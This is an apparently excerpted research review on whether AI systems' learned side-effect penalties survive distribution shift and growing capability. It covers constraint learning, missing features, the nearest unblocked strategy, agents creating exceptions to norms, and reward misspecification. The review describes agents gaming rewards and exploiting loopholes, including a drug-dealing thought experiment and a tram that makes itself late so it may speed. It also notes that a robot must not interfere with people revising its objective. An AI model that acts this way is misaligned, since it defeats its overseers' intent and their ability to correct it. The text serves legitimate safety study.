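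Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a way to choose such rules when people disagree about values. They would align each AI system with standards suited to its social role, such as general-purpose assistant. Everyone with a stake in the system would negotiate those standards. They argue that this can limit harm and benefit everyone despite their different values. This resembles Armstrong's remark that people with very different values can agree on what counts as low impact. For example, a devout patient and an atheist might disagree about what makes a life good but still both want a doctor to ask before altering their moods.

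Negotiation still depends on preferences, since people can't agree on how to limit harm without saying what harms them. They may accept a general standard but disagree about a particular case. But they can agree on a standard like "ask first" for different reasons, and a system can follow it without working out whose reasons are best.

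## Does learned avoidance hold in situations the training did not cover?

A standard like "ask first" helps only if the system can tell when it should ask. This is easiest in situations like the ones it learned from. Researchers call it a distribution shift when the system later acts in situations that differ from those.

Three kinds of change from training matter for side effects. The system may encounter new states with familiar features, such as a larger room with the same kinds of floor. It may get a new task, where the same features matter but different side effects would help it complete the task. Or it may encounter something that people mind but its features don't describe.

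### New states with familiar features

The box-pushing robot's learned penalties depended on the surface, not the robot's position, so they would still apply throughout a much larger room with the same three surfaces. Saisubramanian and colleagues consider this an advantage of their approach, provided the robot's description of each state is "sufficiently rich" to learn about side effects.

A robot that only copies people does worse. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) describes a copied policy that repeats an expert's choices in states the expert visited and picks actions at random everywhere else. In a new environment, this policy can behave meaninglessly and may break the constraints that apply there. Shah's definition of narrow value learning includes imitation, so some narrow learners fail under the mildest kind of shift.

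A learned score can also fail when every feature is familiar, because it can be accurate on its training data and still lead to a bad choice. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved this for a learner that sees which of two actions a person prefers. They assume that an action's true score r is a weighted sum of known features, and that the person is Boltzmann-rational, which for two actions a and b means preferring a with probability

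exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)))

The learner picks the weights that make the person's answers most probable, within a limit on the weights' size, and then takes the action with the highest estimated score. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four actions in which the chosen action's true score is on average at least 0.1 points below the best action's, no matter how many comparisons the learner is trained on.

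Their numbers could describe a robot that can cross a wooden floor by four routes. Scratching the floor is worth −1 and taking a quick route is worth +0.1.

| Route | True score |
|---|---|
| Quick, scratches the floor | −0.9 |
| Slow, scratches the floor | −1 |
| Slow, no scratches | 0 |
| Quick, no scratches | 0.1 |

Suppose the robot sees 10,000 comparisons, and 9,999 of them are between the two routes that scratch the floor. It learns a lot about speed from these but nothing about scratches. The last comparison is between the two slow routes. By the formula, the person has a 73% chance of choosing the clean route and a 27% chance of choosing the one that scratches. If they choose the one that scratches, the robot infers that people like scratches, takes a scratching route, and loses at least 1 point compared with the best route. Its average loss is therefore at least 0.27, and more comparisons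 between scratching routes wouldn't lower this minimum.

If the robot gives scratches a weight of +1 instead of −1, its training error is still tiny. It is off by 2 in one comparison out of 10,000, so the average squared error is 4/10,000, or 0.0004. This average counts each situation as often as it appears in the data, but the robot goes wherever its estimated reward is highest, and a rarely tested mistake can easily produce the highest estimate. Zhu and colleagues link their result to an earlier finding by Gao and colleagues, who trained policies on learned rewards and saw the true reward first rise and then fall.

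One remedy is pessimism, which means lowering each score according to how uncertain it is. The uncertainty about a weight shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons that bear on it. Here it is about 0.01 for speed and 1 for scratches. If the robot subtracts twice the uncertainty (an invented multiplier), the quick clean route scores 0.1 − 0.02 = 0.08. The quick scratching route scores 1.1 − 2 = −0.9, so the robot doesn't scratch the floor, even after the misleading answer. Zhu and colleagues proved that in their four-action case the pessimistic learner's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons.

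Pessimism requires the designer to choose a reference point from which to measure uncertainty, because comparisons reveal only differences between actions. The calculation above used the slow clean route. Zhu and colleagues' rule of thumb is to use the features that are most common in the data, but in this example those belong to a scratching route. Leaving the floor alone would then be the uncertain option, and the robot would go on scratching it even if the person's one relevant answer had been correct. Pessimism keeps a robot close to familiar behaviour, so it helps only if that behaviour was acceptable.

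It also needs some data about the best action. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) derives similar bounds for greedy and pessimistic learners. It notes that a bound is vacuous when the relevant measure of coverage is infinite, which happens when the data leave out the actions that matter.

Familiar features can also change in importance. A robot that learned to work near a cold stove may have often been 10 centimetres from it, but that distance matters much more when the stove is hot. Forsey-Smerek, Julie Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, treat the person's wish for safety as constant and learn separately how context changes the importance of each feature. In their study, 12 participants taught a system their own context-dependent preferences. The method suits the stove example, but only if the system has some measure of heat, because otherwise it cannot distinguish a hot stove from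 a cold one.

### New tasks with familiar features

A penalty that was large enough for one task may be too small for another. In the earlier example, RLSP might infer that breaking a vase lowers Alice's reward by 4 points. The agent would then avoid breaking the vase for a shortcut worth 0.02 points, but would still break it for one worth 5. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) contrasts this with a learned constraint, which rules out a state regardless of the new reward.

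The difficulty is finding out what the constraints are. In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) assumed that the learner knows how to score each way of doing the task. The learner searches for ways that score better than the demonstrator's. If the demonstrator did as well as the rules allowed, each better way must break a rule. However, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) found in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* that this kind of inference is typically too strict, forbidding everything the expert did not do. They use demonstrations of several tasks to rule out unnecessary constraints. For example, someone who never opens the fridge while clearing the table may open it to make a sandwich, which shows that opening it is allowed.

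Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, instead work out what is certainly allowed. Their method doesn't require knowing what each demonstrator was trying to achieve. It assumes only that all the demonstrations are safe and that the rules are linear in features the designer supplies.

Let f(π) be the list of feature totals that a policy π can expect to run up, discounted over time. A hidden rule gives each feature a weight, φ, and sets a limit, ξ, so that a policy is safe if

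φ · f(π) ≤ ξ

Suppose two demonstrated policies are safe, and a third has feature totals that are a weighted average of theirs, with weights λ and 1 − λ. Its cost is

λ φ · f(π₁) + (1 − λ) φ · f(π₂)

This is an average of two numbers that are both at or below ξ, so it can't be above ξ. The same holds for any number of rules and demonstrations. So every policy whose feature totals are a weighted average of the demonstrated ones is safe, even though the learner never finds out what φ and ξ are.

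For example, two drivers at a crossroads might be measured on how many seconds they spend above the speed limit and how many they spend too close to the car in front. The driver turning left has totals of 4 and 1, and the driver turning right has 1 and 3. The hidden rule is that twice the first number plus three times the second must not exceed 11, and both drivers score exactly 11. A car now has to go straight on, which neither driver demonstrated.

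| Plan for going straight on | Speeding | Too close | Hidden cost (limit 11) | Guaranteed safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway between the two drivers | 2.5 | 2 | 11 | Yes |
| Highest value of each feature | 4 | 3 | 17 | No |
| Lowest value of each feature | 1 | 1 | 5 | No |

The second plan is unsafe, but a learner that set a separate limit for each feature would have allowed it, because each of its numbers appears in a safe demonstration. The third plan is safe, but the learner can't establish this because it has no information that either quantity is harmful. The demonstrations would also fit a rule requiring the two numbers to add up to at least 4. Lindner and colleagues proved that their safe set is as large as it can be without further assumptions, because for any policy outside it, some set of rules fits all the demonstrations and forbids that policy. Adding a demonstration from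 a third driver who never sped or drove too close, with totals of 0 and 0, would bring the third plan into the safe set.

The guarantee carries over to the new goal because the rule depends only on the feature totals. Going straight on changes the reward but not the weights or the limit. The algorithm describes its safe set with linear inequalities and passes them to an ordinary planner along with the new reward. In the example with two drivers, the inequalities require the car to speed for at least one second because neither driver sped for less. This absurd requirement results from having so few demonstrations.

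"Safe" here means safe on average. Nine trips with a cost of 0 and one with a cost of 110 average 11, which satisfies the rule. Averaging may be acceptable for following another car slightly too closely, but not for hitting one, so a designer would need a separate collision rule with a limit at or near zero.

Lindner and colleagues also proved that a learned penalty can't always reproduce a rule like this. Suppose a household allows a robot to cross the rug on at most three trips in four, and crossing saves 1 point. The robot always crosses if the penalty is below 1 and never crosses if it is above 1. At exactly 1, both routes score the same, so crossing every time is still optimal. On a different task where crossing saves 3 points, the penalty would have to be 3, so no single penalty works for both tasks.

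The experimental results match the proofs. In simulated 10-by-10 grids with limits on how often an agent could visit certain squares, the constraint learner stayed safe with new goals and with changed dynamics (how actions affect the world), while none of the methods that inferred a reward learned safe policies. Copying the demonstrations was safe with new goals but not when the dynamics changed. In a driving simulation, researchers trained the constraint learner on left and right turns and tested it on driving straight, then trained it among cautious drivers and tested it among aggressive ones. It stayed safe in both tests, whereas the reward learners usually avoided crashes but ignored speed limits and safe distances.

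Some of that safety came from the car stopping before the junction, and earning no reward, when the planner found no acceptable plan. The car needed about 200 demonstrations to drive well. These all came from simulated drivers, so the tests don't show how the method copes with real drivers, who sometimes break the rules. The guarantee of good performance is also weaker than the guarantee of safety because it assumes that new tasks come from the same distribution as the demonstrated ones. If a task is very unusual, the car may stay safe by not completing it.

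### When an inferred reward transfers

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied the reverse problem, in which the learner knows the constraints and has to infer the reward. They proved a stricter result, that the inferred reward is guaranteed to produce the right behaviour under any new limits and after any small change in the dynamics only if it equals the true reward plus a constant. The constant doesn't matter because adding the same number to every action's reward doesn't change which action is best. The proof assumes that the person has some chance of taking every action, as the Boltzmann-rational Alice does.

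One of their examples has two actions and a rule that the second may make up at most three quarters of the choices. Suppose the second action is crossing the rug, and that it is worth 2 points more to Alice than going round. She would cross on 88% of trips without the rule, but the rule limits her to 75%. An observer who knows the rule can infer only that crossing is worth at least 1.10 points more to her, since a Boltzmann-rational person with a 1.10-point preference would cross on 75% of trips even without the rule. Under the rule, a preference of 1.10, 2 or 5 points would lead to the same behaviour.

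Once the household lifts the rule, Alice crosses on 88% of trips, a robot that inferred 1.10 crosses on 75%, and one that inferred 5 crosses on 99%. All the inferences fitted the original behaviour perfectly, so it did not reveal these differences.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved that this kind of general transfer is impossible when there is more than one state and the learner may consider any reward. Restricting the reward to a few features can make transfer possible, but only if no combination of those features matches the costs in the constraints or certain other changes to the reward that leave behaviour the same. The rug example does not meet this condition because the reward and the rule both concern crossing the rug.

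Learned avoidance also transfers better when the evidence is more varied. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that, under certain conditions, a reward learned from two experts transfers to any dynamics if the experts worked under sufficiently different dynamics. With a single expert, the paper's conditions cover only small changes in dynamics. A cleaning robot would therefore learn more from watching people with the same preferences in two very different buildings than from watching for twice as long in one.

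These results are somewhat encouraging for narrow learning because the short list of features that helps make it narrow can also make transfer possible. But every guarantee so far assumes that the list contains everything people mind.

### Features the system never had

Arbital gives an example of learned avoidance failing in a situation the training did not cover. Programmers teach a system which things are "people" and must not come to harm. They label Alice, Bob and Carol as people, and rocks, shoes and cats as not people, although cats are sometimes valuable to people. The programmers aren't sure about chimpanzees, dolphins and the system itself, so the system should ask about those. They don't think to include a cryonically suspended brain, frozen after death in the hope that future doctors can revive the person.

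Suppose the system describes each thing by whether it moves, speaks and is warm. Alice has all three traits, and a rock has none. The frozen brain also has none, so the system treats it like a rock. The system won't ask about the brain either, because the brain doesn't resemble a chimpanzee. Arbital argues that anyone who wants to avoid harming people should presume the brain is a person until proven otherwise, because someone might be able to revive it. None of the training cases depended on whether something could be revived.

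More data of the same kind can't help, because any penalty that depends only on those three features gives the brain and the rock the same score. Pessimism doesn't help either, since the system may have thousands of examples of rocks and very little uncertainty about them. The guarantee for mixtures of safe demonstrations also fails, because a plan that moves a frozen brain into the sun has the same feature totals as one that moves a rock there, and many safe demonstrations may involve moving rocks.

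Real systems would have more than three features, and some would have extensive information about cryonics. But the learned penalty may still leave out facts that are in the system's model of the world, because nothing in the training examples required their use. This is easier to fix than a complete lack of information, since a person could add an example, but only if they noticed the gap.

A fixed impact measure might do better here. Relative reachability, for example, would penalise thawing the brain because thawing is irreversible, even if the system had no concept of a person. It would also discourage the system from crushing rocks, which is inconvenient, but needlessly protecting a rock is a much less serious mistake than thawing the brain.

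### Can a system detect that a feature is missing?

People's behaviour sometimes reveals that a robot has no way to represent something they care about. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a person who keeps pushing a robot arm down because she wants it to carry cups close to the table. The robot has no feature for height above the table, so none of the preferences it can represent explains her pushes.

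Most methods would pick the best available explanation of the person's behavior, even if it fits poorly. Bobu and colleagues' robot also estimates how well any explanation fits, using a number β. In the Boltzmann model, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(−βC), where C is the action's cost under a supposed preference. A high β means that the person acts consistently with that preference, and a β of 0 means that she seems to act at random.

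Suppose, as an invented example, that pushing the arm down scores 1 point lower than leaving it alone under every preference the robot can represent. If β is 3, the chance of each push is about 5%, and the chance of four in a row is about 5 in a million. If β is 0, those chances are 50% and about 6%. After four pushes, the robot should therefore put much more weight on β being close to 0. People rarely push robots at random, so a β near 0 suggests that the robot's model of what they care about is wrong.

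The main weakness of this method, as Bobu and colleagues point out, is that the existing features sometimes explain the person's behaviour well enough by accident. For example, if the robot has a feature for distance from the person's face, it may wrongly conclude that she is pushing the arm away from her face. A richer set of features makes such accidental explanations more common, so the robot needs more varied input to rule them all out.

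In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) look for features on the robot's list that people have not taught properly. In their example, someone shows a robot how to carry a cup of coffee across a table. She keeps the cup upright every time, but its distance from a laptop varies. She may not care about the laptop, or she may have been concentrating on the coffee, and the demonstrations fit both explanations equally well.

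The method measures how much each feature varies across demonstrations. It compares this variation with simulated demonstrations in which the demonstrator either controlled the feature or ignored it, and finds the set of features that people most probably neglected. The robot then reports, for example, that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations. When it learns from the old and new demonstrations together, it gives the new ones more weight on the features it asked about.

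In simulation, this generally recovered the true reward faster than asking about features at random. In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, demonstrations that followed an explanation raised the quality of the learned behaviour by about 2% of the possible range. Demonstrations given without an explanation, or after a display of the robot's current behaviour, lowered it by about the same amount. The difference was statistically clear but small. Participants were told all four goals in advance, and the explanations always named the correct neglected feature, so the study tested whether explanations help people teach, not whether the robot could identify that feature itself.

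The method can misjudge a feature that could not vary during training. If the laptop was in the far corner during every demonstration, its distance from the cup hardly changed, and the robot may conclude that the person was carefully controlling that distance. RLSP has a similar problem with the vase that Alice never walked past.

The robot can ask about the laptop only because "distance to the laptop" is already on its list. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) extends the approach to questions about which of two behaviours a person prefers, and also assumes a list of candidate features. Both papers mention that language models can help write the list. A longer list leaves fewer gaps, but these methods cannot check what is still missing.

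Bobu and colleagues' method can detect a feature that nobody listed, but only after a person's behaviour has conflicted with the robot's model. That works for cups, because the person is there and can push the robot's arm. With the frozen brain, the first sign of a problem might be someone's reaction after the brain has thawed.

### Which shifts a narrow learner survives

A narrow learner can handle new states if its training data covered the features that separate good plans from bad ones. The total amount of data doesn't reliably predict this, as the scratched floor example shows. New tasks are harder, but a learner can stay safe on them if it has learned constraints from safe and varied demonstrations, and if people accept that it will sometimes do nothing. A penalty learned on one task is less reliable than a constraint, because the next task may have a larger reward for ignoring it.

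Learned avoidance has no general protection against a missing feature, and Shah's definition of narrow value learning does not include any. In practice, the system can leave its domain without any sign of it. Asking people again after deployment would catch some of these cases, if the harm is visible and not yet permanent. The systems in these examples encounter gaps by accident, but a more capable system may find them by searching for better plans.

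## Does learned avoidance hold as systems become more capable?

A learned penalty can fail even if the world stays as it was in training. A robot given a better planner or a stronger arm can find and carry out plans that it couldn't while people were giving it feedback. Its penalties may have worked partly because it was too limited to find a way around them.

A more capable robot may find a harmful plan that its penalties don't cover, or take more and more from something nobody thought to protect. People will also give capable systems bigger jobs, and some of these have large effects however carefully the system does them.

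### The nearest unblocked strategy

Suppose a robot has learned a penalty for pushing boxes over a rug. A simple robot goes around the rug, but one that can also pull things might drag the rug out of the way and leave it in a puddle. This incurs no penalty because no box crossed the rug. Alignment researchers call such a plan the nearest unblocked strategy, because of all the plans the prohibition doesn't cover, it is the closest to the forbidden one.

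In the standard thought experiment, a system is built to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin, so its programmers subtract 100 points for that. It turns to cocaine, and then to inventing a drug that isn't on any list. When the programmers forbid it to drug people at all, it considers paying humans to do it, and later running an advertising campaign for heroin. After one more patch, it goes back to helping landladies. The programmers would see the same good behaviour whether they had ruled out every harmful plan or the system had not yet thought of the next one. In the story, it next thinks of altering people's brains directly, and by then it is too capable for anyone to edit.

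This problem arises only when a system searches for plans and judges them by their results, in a world with too many alternatives for anyone to list. In noughts and crosses, a designer who forbids the centre square can check that no other square does the same job. The problem also arises only when the designer has no exact definition of success. A chess program doesn't need a growing list of forbidden positions, because the rules define exactly what counts as a win.

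A more capable robot can consider more plans, which makes it more likely to find a harmful one that a learned prohibition misses. Suppose the prohibition covers 99% of the harmful plans that would otherwise score higher than the robot's best safe plan. A robot that considers 10 such plans has about a 10% chance of finding one that the prohibition misses. With 100 plans the chance is 63%, and with 1,000 it is nearly certain. A single missed plan is enough to cause harm, because the robot takes whichever plan scores highest. If the prohibition covered 99.9% of harmful plans, the chance with 1,000 plans would still be 63%. The calculation assumes that the gaps are independent, and real ones probably cluster, but a longer search still gives the robot more chances to find one.

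Fixed impact measures have the same weakness. Arbital points out that a system has an incentive to look for loopholes in any definition of impact that restricts it. Better knowledge can also make a measure ineffective, even if the system never looks for loopholes. In training, a system might have a simple model of the world in which most actions affect only a few things, so a penalty on the number of things affected favours plans with few side effects. If the system later learns enough physics to realise that every action slightly disturbs everything, all its plans will incur the maximum penalty, and the penalty will no longer affect which plan it chooses.

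One response is to start from the same cautious default as Zhang and colleagues' robot and forbid all changes except a few known ones. *Worrying about the Vase* (Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, 2018) called this whitelisting. The agent sees examples of acceptable changes to objects and is penalized for any other change. In 100 randomly generated gridworlds, with reasonable levels of sensor noise, Turner's agent reached its goal every time without side effects, while an ordinary learner broke more than 80 vases. Because the agent avoids changes that are not on the list, gaining a new ability doesn't automatically allow it to make new kinds of changes.

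A whitelist depends on how the agent describes the world. Erasing a hard drive with a strong magnet incurs no penalty, because the agent still classifies it as a hard drive. An agent penalised for breaking up a tiled floor might start treating the floor as separate tiles, then remove them one by one without penalty. Turner doubted that the method would keep working in much more capable systems. One commenter thought it might suit housecleaning robots but would probably stop helping at some level of capability between those and superintelligence.

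In the comments on his essay about norms, Shah said it was too early to tell how serious the problem would be. He considered nearest unblocked strategies very likely if the norms were hardcoded and never changed, but thought things might be fine if the norms kept changing at the same rate as the world.

Another reader of the essay gave an example of why a good norm might need to change. Suppose a norm lets people say whatever they like and encourages them to be interesting. This works among humans because nobody is interesting enough to override a listener's judgement, but a system with superhuman skill could do so while following the same norm. Shah agreed that this was a potential problem, and grouped it with other rapid technological changes that might require norms to change just as quickly. Societies usually revise norms after people have seen some harm, so Shah's condition is easiest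 to meet when the early harms are small and visible.

Christiano accepted the basic reasoning but doubted that it described systems anyone sensible would build. He thought many other problems would also doom a design that maximises an explicit goal minus penalties for the bad solutions people have thought of. His opponent expected advanced systems to maximise something over a rich set of options, whatever their designers called it. The penalty learners described earlier have roughly the form Christiano rejected. Their penalties come from people's feedback rather than a programmer's list, which makes them easier to extend, but a strong enough planner can still search well beyond the options the feedback covered.

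### Creating the exception

When a rule has exceptions, an agent can formally comply with it but defeat its purpose, for example by deliberately creating a situation in which the rule doesn't apply. Alcaraz (2026) calls this norm avoidance in a doctoral thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*. During the COVID-19 lockdowns, some people seem to have adopted dogs partly because dog owners could go out for walks. In one version of Pac-Man, researchers forbade the player to eat ghosts, except that it could eat an orange ghost next to it in self-defence. Eating ghosts earned points, so the player had a reason to move next to orange ones.

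In Alcaraz's terms, a norm is defeated when an exception to it applies. Acting against a norm is a violation if the norm is in force, but only a failure to comply if the norm is defeated. An agent that loses points only for violations can therefore avoid the penalty by making an exception apply before it acts against the norm.

Using an exception is sometimes legitimate. Alcaraz excuses an agent if something other than the agent defeated the norm and the agent had no compliant way to reach its goal. The agent is also excused if it defeated the norm itself while properly pursuing another goal that it couldn't have reached otherwise. The formal definition seems to require both excuses at once, but in the thesis's own cases either one is enough.

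Alcaraz tested agents on six small decision problems with no randomness. In one, a tram may exceed the speed limit only when it is late. The tram earns more reward by waiting at a stop to pick up extra passengers, which makes it late, and then speeding. An agent that simply maximised its reward behaved correctly in only one of the six problems, where an obstacle blocked a car's sole route and driving on the pavement was therefore acceptable.

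The proposed remedy ranks several learned scores and uses each lower score only to break ties on those above it. In the simplest version, the agent first minimises expected violations, then minimises non-compliance with norms that it is responsible for defeating, and considers its reward last. Alcaraz holds an agent responsible if another available action would have made the exception less likely. The tram could have left on time, so it is responsible for being late, and the ranking rules out making up the time by speeding. This version was correct in four of the six cases.

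A second version ranks reaching the agent's goals first, then complying with norms in general, then the reward. It was correct in five of the six cases, adding the one where a road is blocked but a longer legal detour exists. A third version, which also allows exceptions that arise on the way to a separate legitimate goal, was correct in all six.

The case that separates the last two versions is a smart grid where an agent may buy energy from the national grid only if it has consumed less than the optimal amount from a shared pool. The agent gives some of its share to its neighbours, which makes it eligible to buy. Alcaraz thinks it should then buy, but suggests the second version to anyone who disagrees. So the third version's perfect score partly reflects a judgement about the restriction's purpose that the algorithm can't make.

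The evidence is also limited because Alcaraz designed both the cases and the methods. Designers must supply the norms and their exceptions, and the last two versions also require information about which states count as reaching a goal. The tests compare ways of choosing actions, not weaker agents with stronger ones. But they show that fully maximising the reward can lead an agent to exploit an exception that a less thorough agent might never have found.

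Alcaraz expects agents that learn from demonstrations not to exploit exceptions, provided the demonstrators don't. That is plausible for a robot that copies people, but less so for one that infers a rule and then makes its own plans. For example, a robot may have learned that it can cross the rug only when the other route is blocked. If it is better at planning than its teachers, it could block that route with a box so that it can cross the rug.

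### Taking from whatever the penalties leave out

A robot can do great harm just by continuing to improve its score on an incomplete objective, even if it never exploits an exception or a badly worded rule. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proved this for a simple model of a person and a robot.

The model describes each state s of the world by L attributes, and the person's utility, U(s), rises with each of them. The attributes compete for limited resources, so a state is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C rises whenever any attribute rises. The robot's objective includes only J of the attributes, with J < L, and the robot keeps increasing this objective as far as it can.

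If an attribute missing from the robot's objective is above its lowest possible level, the robot can lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the objective includes. This increases its score, so the robot has not yet reached a final state. If it ever settles on one, every attribute missing from its objective must be at its minimum.

That may be harmless if the minimum is tolerable. The main theorem gives conditions under which it is harmful. It assumes that for every number u, the possible states with a utility of at least u form a compact set, which here means roughly that going too far in any direction makes the world either impossible or bad. Under this condition, if some omitted attribute can fall low enough, a robot pursuing an incomplete objective will eventually push the person's utility below any given level, whichever attributes the designer included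 and however the robot searches. The condition is also necessary, because without it a robot can maximise at least one incomplete objective without this result.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but include only two of these in the objective. When those two were revenue and engagement quality, true utility rose at first, then levelled off and fell. Whichever two the designers chose, it eventually fell below its starting point.

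The same thing can happen to a robot that has learned most of the relevant side effects correctly. Suppose a farm robot has the task of watering a field, and can move water between the field, a pond, an orchard and a neighbour's well. It has learned penalties for letting the pond or the orchard dry out, but nobody mentioned the well. Let x be the water level in each place relative to the minimum people need, so a negative x is a shortage. Each level is worth 1 − 2⁻ˣ to the people concerned, so extra water adds less and less value, while a shortage gets rapidly worse as it grows.

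The field, the pond and the orchard start at 0, and the well starts at 4. The robot takes water from the well and spreads it evenly over the three places that affect its score.

| Water taken from the well | Field, pond and orchard (each) | Well | Robot's score | Total value to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| 6 | 2 | −2 | 2.25 | −0.75 |
| 9 | 3 | −5 | 2.63 | −28.38 |

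If the pump can take only three units, the total value to people more than doubles, and the farmer would conclude that the penalties work. With a pump that can take nine, the same penalties don't prevent serious harm, because the last three units raise the robot's score by less than 0.4 but lower the total value by more than 27. Larger penalties for the pond and the orchard wouldn't protect the neighbour, because they would only give the robot more reason to use the well.

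### What the theorem leaves open

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe two changes to the model that avoid this result. In one, the robot must keep every omitted attribute exactly as it was, so any gain in its score is a real gain. On the farm, this would protect the well, but the robot would do nothing, because the well holds all the spare water. They acknowledge that it is hard to make a robot leave a large and unknown set of attributes alone, which is what impact measures attempt.

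The other change lets a person switch the robot off or revise its objective at regular intervals. This is not enough by itself. In the worst case, the robot might ruin an omitted attribute for a negligible gain before the first check, so the only guaranteed protection is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add the assumption that the robot wastes nothing, so it takes water only to use it elsewhere. The person can then compare the attributes by their sensitivity:

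(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

The sensitivity of attribute i is roughly the value of a little more of it per unit of resources used. If the objective includes the attributes with the highest sensitivities, small gains in the robot's score are also gains for the person. At the start, an extra unit of water is worth 16 times as much in the field as in the well, so the objective can safely leave out the well. Once the robot has moved three units, water is worth the same everywhere, and the farmer should stop the robot.

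This guarantee fails if the robot changes the world too quickly for people to react. If the farmer checks once a day, a pump that moves one unit a day is safe, but one that moves nine will have ruined the well by the first check. A faster robot therefore needs more frequent supervision even if its penalties are no worse than before. The robot must also not interfere with people's ability to revise its objective.

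If the designer combines both changes, and U and C have suitable shapes, the process reaches the best possible state. At each step, the person includes only the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivities, and the robot leaves the rest unchanged. The farm robot could first bring the field and the well to 2 each, then the pond and the well to 1 each, and finally the orchard and the field to 1 each. The total value is then 2, the most this amount of water can provide.

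With the second remedy, the robot never has to learn why the neighbour needs the well, but its supervisor has to know how much water matters in each place, including the well, and revise the objective in time. The remedy therefore relies on the supervisor for some of the knowledge about values that the robot would otherwise need, and it can't help with problems that nobody has noticed.

The theorem applies only when a robot can always improve its score and the attributes compete with each other. The robot with the box finishes when it delivers the box, and it saves at most 0.02 points by breaking the vase. A vase and a dry floor usually don't compete, since a robot can protect both with little effort. The theorem is more worrying for open-ended work, such as running a farm or raising a company's revenue, where further gains are always possible.

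Experiments suggest that harm tends to increase with capability, but unevenly. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on flawed rewards in four simulated environments, including traffic control. They varied the agents' network size, training time, and the precision of their observations and actions. More capable agents often earned more stated reward but less true reward. In some cases, the true reward dropped sharply once capability passed a threshold, so tests on slightly weaker agents would have given little warning.

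Gao and colleagues later found a weaker relationship for language models trained on learned rewards. The gap between learned and true reward was about the same for larger models as for smaller ones. It depended much more on how strongly training optimized the learned reward, and it was smaller when the reward had been learned from more data. A larger model is therefore not necessarily more dangerous in this respect, though developers who want more from a system may well optimize more strongly.

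### Tasks that can't have small effects

Some tasks have large effects even when the system does them well. In the comments on *Worrying about the Vase*, a reader asked whether avoiding side effects would play any role in long-term AI safety. People might eventually tell a system to make money or win a war, and the reader thought it would then need a detailed model of the user's values to choose between the effects.

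A system that makes money may please its customers, which is usually good, but it shouldn't let anyone improperly influence an election through its product. It shouldn't hack a bank, though it may exploit a quirk in the stock market. A system fighting a war should kill only combatants, treat prisoners humanely and protect civilians, but it shouldn't value civilian lives so highly that it can't defeat an enemy that uses human shields. The reader argued that a system with such a detailed model of values could also use it on smaller tasks, making a separate method for avoiding side effects unnecessary.

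One reply was that people may not know whether a system has learned their values correctly, so a separate limit on its impact would be a useful backup, like an off switch. This is a good reason to limit impact in small tasks, but a weaker one in a task like winning a war, because a limit tight enough to catch a mistake might also stop the system from doing what people asked.

Another researcher thought the system could sort effects without a full model of values. Given a plan to make money, the system would list the plan's effects, check each one against a scoring function, and confirm that the list explained all of the plan's consequences. The researcher said the scoring function need not be a utility function and might be better if it were conservative.

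The first reader was sceptical. People would be happy for the system to invent and sell useful gadgets, but not for it to run a Ponzi scheme, sell a terrorist the design of a biological weapon, or sell gadgets that might catch fire. The reader couldn't see how a scoring function could separate these cases without being a utility function.

The two researchers were partly using the term "utility function" differently. In the technical sense from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, an agent with a utility function ranks uncertain prospects by their average score. The second researcher agreed that the score had to reflect what people want, but said it did not have to take this form. People may not want a system to cause either X or its opposite.

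Suppose, for example, that people want the system to stay out of an election between two candidates. If it scores one candidate's victory higher than the other's, it has a reason to interfere. If it scores them equally, the scores give it no reason not to interfere when doing so helps it make money. To keep it out, the score must also depend on whether the system caused the result. A rule against interfering does this without ranking the candidates.

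The second researcher also mentioned quantilizers, which limit how hard a system searches. A quantilizer starts from a collection of ordinary plans, such as those a person might produce, and picks at random from the best few per cent instead of taking the best one. If one ordinary plan in a million is catastrophic, a plan picked at random from the best 1% has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of being catastrophic. That is up to a hundred times the original risk, but the bound holds without anyone having to define a catastrophe.

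Conservatism in this sense means staying close to what people have already accepted. Christiano (2016) commented on such a proposal, using the example of a system asked to make a safe burrito. The designers could label burritos containing botulinum toxin as bad, but they would also have to think of every other poison. Under the conservative approach, they would instead show the system burritos that happen to contain no toxin and have it make similar ones. This suits burritos and many ordinary businesses, but not tasks with few acceptable examples. Like pessimism about learned scores, it also depends on the familiar methods being harmless.

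The second researcher seems right that making money doesn't require a complete utility function. A system could rule out theft, fraud, weapons and dangerous products, then choose among the remaining plans by profit. But the first reader is right that these rules contain a lot of information about what people object to. The second researcher also admitted that this approach shifts most of the difficulty to translating the system's model of the world into terms people understand.

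War is much harder to handle with prohibitions alone. If the system may never strike when a civilian is present, an enemy can always protect itself with human shields. A rule that allows any strike that brings victory closer gives civilians no protection. Anything in between requires judging how much risk to civilians a particular military gain can justify, and people may also die while the system waits. The second researcher thought "win this war" would be very difficult to define as a goal and suggested giving the system specific military objectives instead.

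### When to update and when to learn more values

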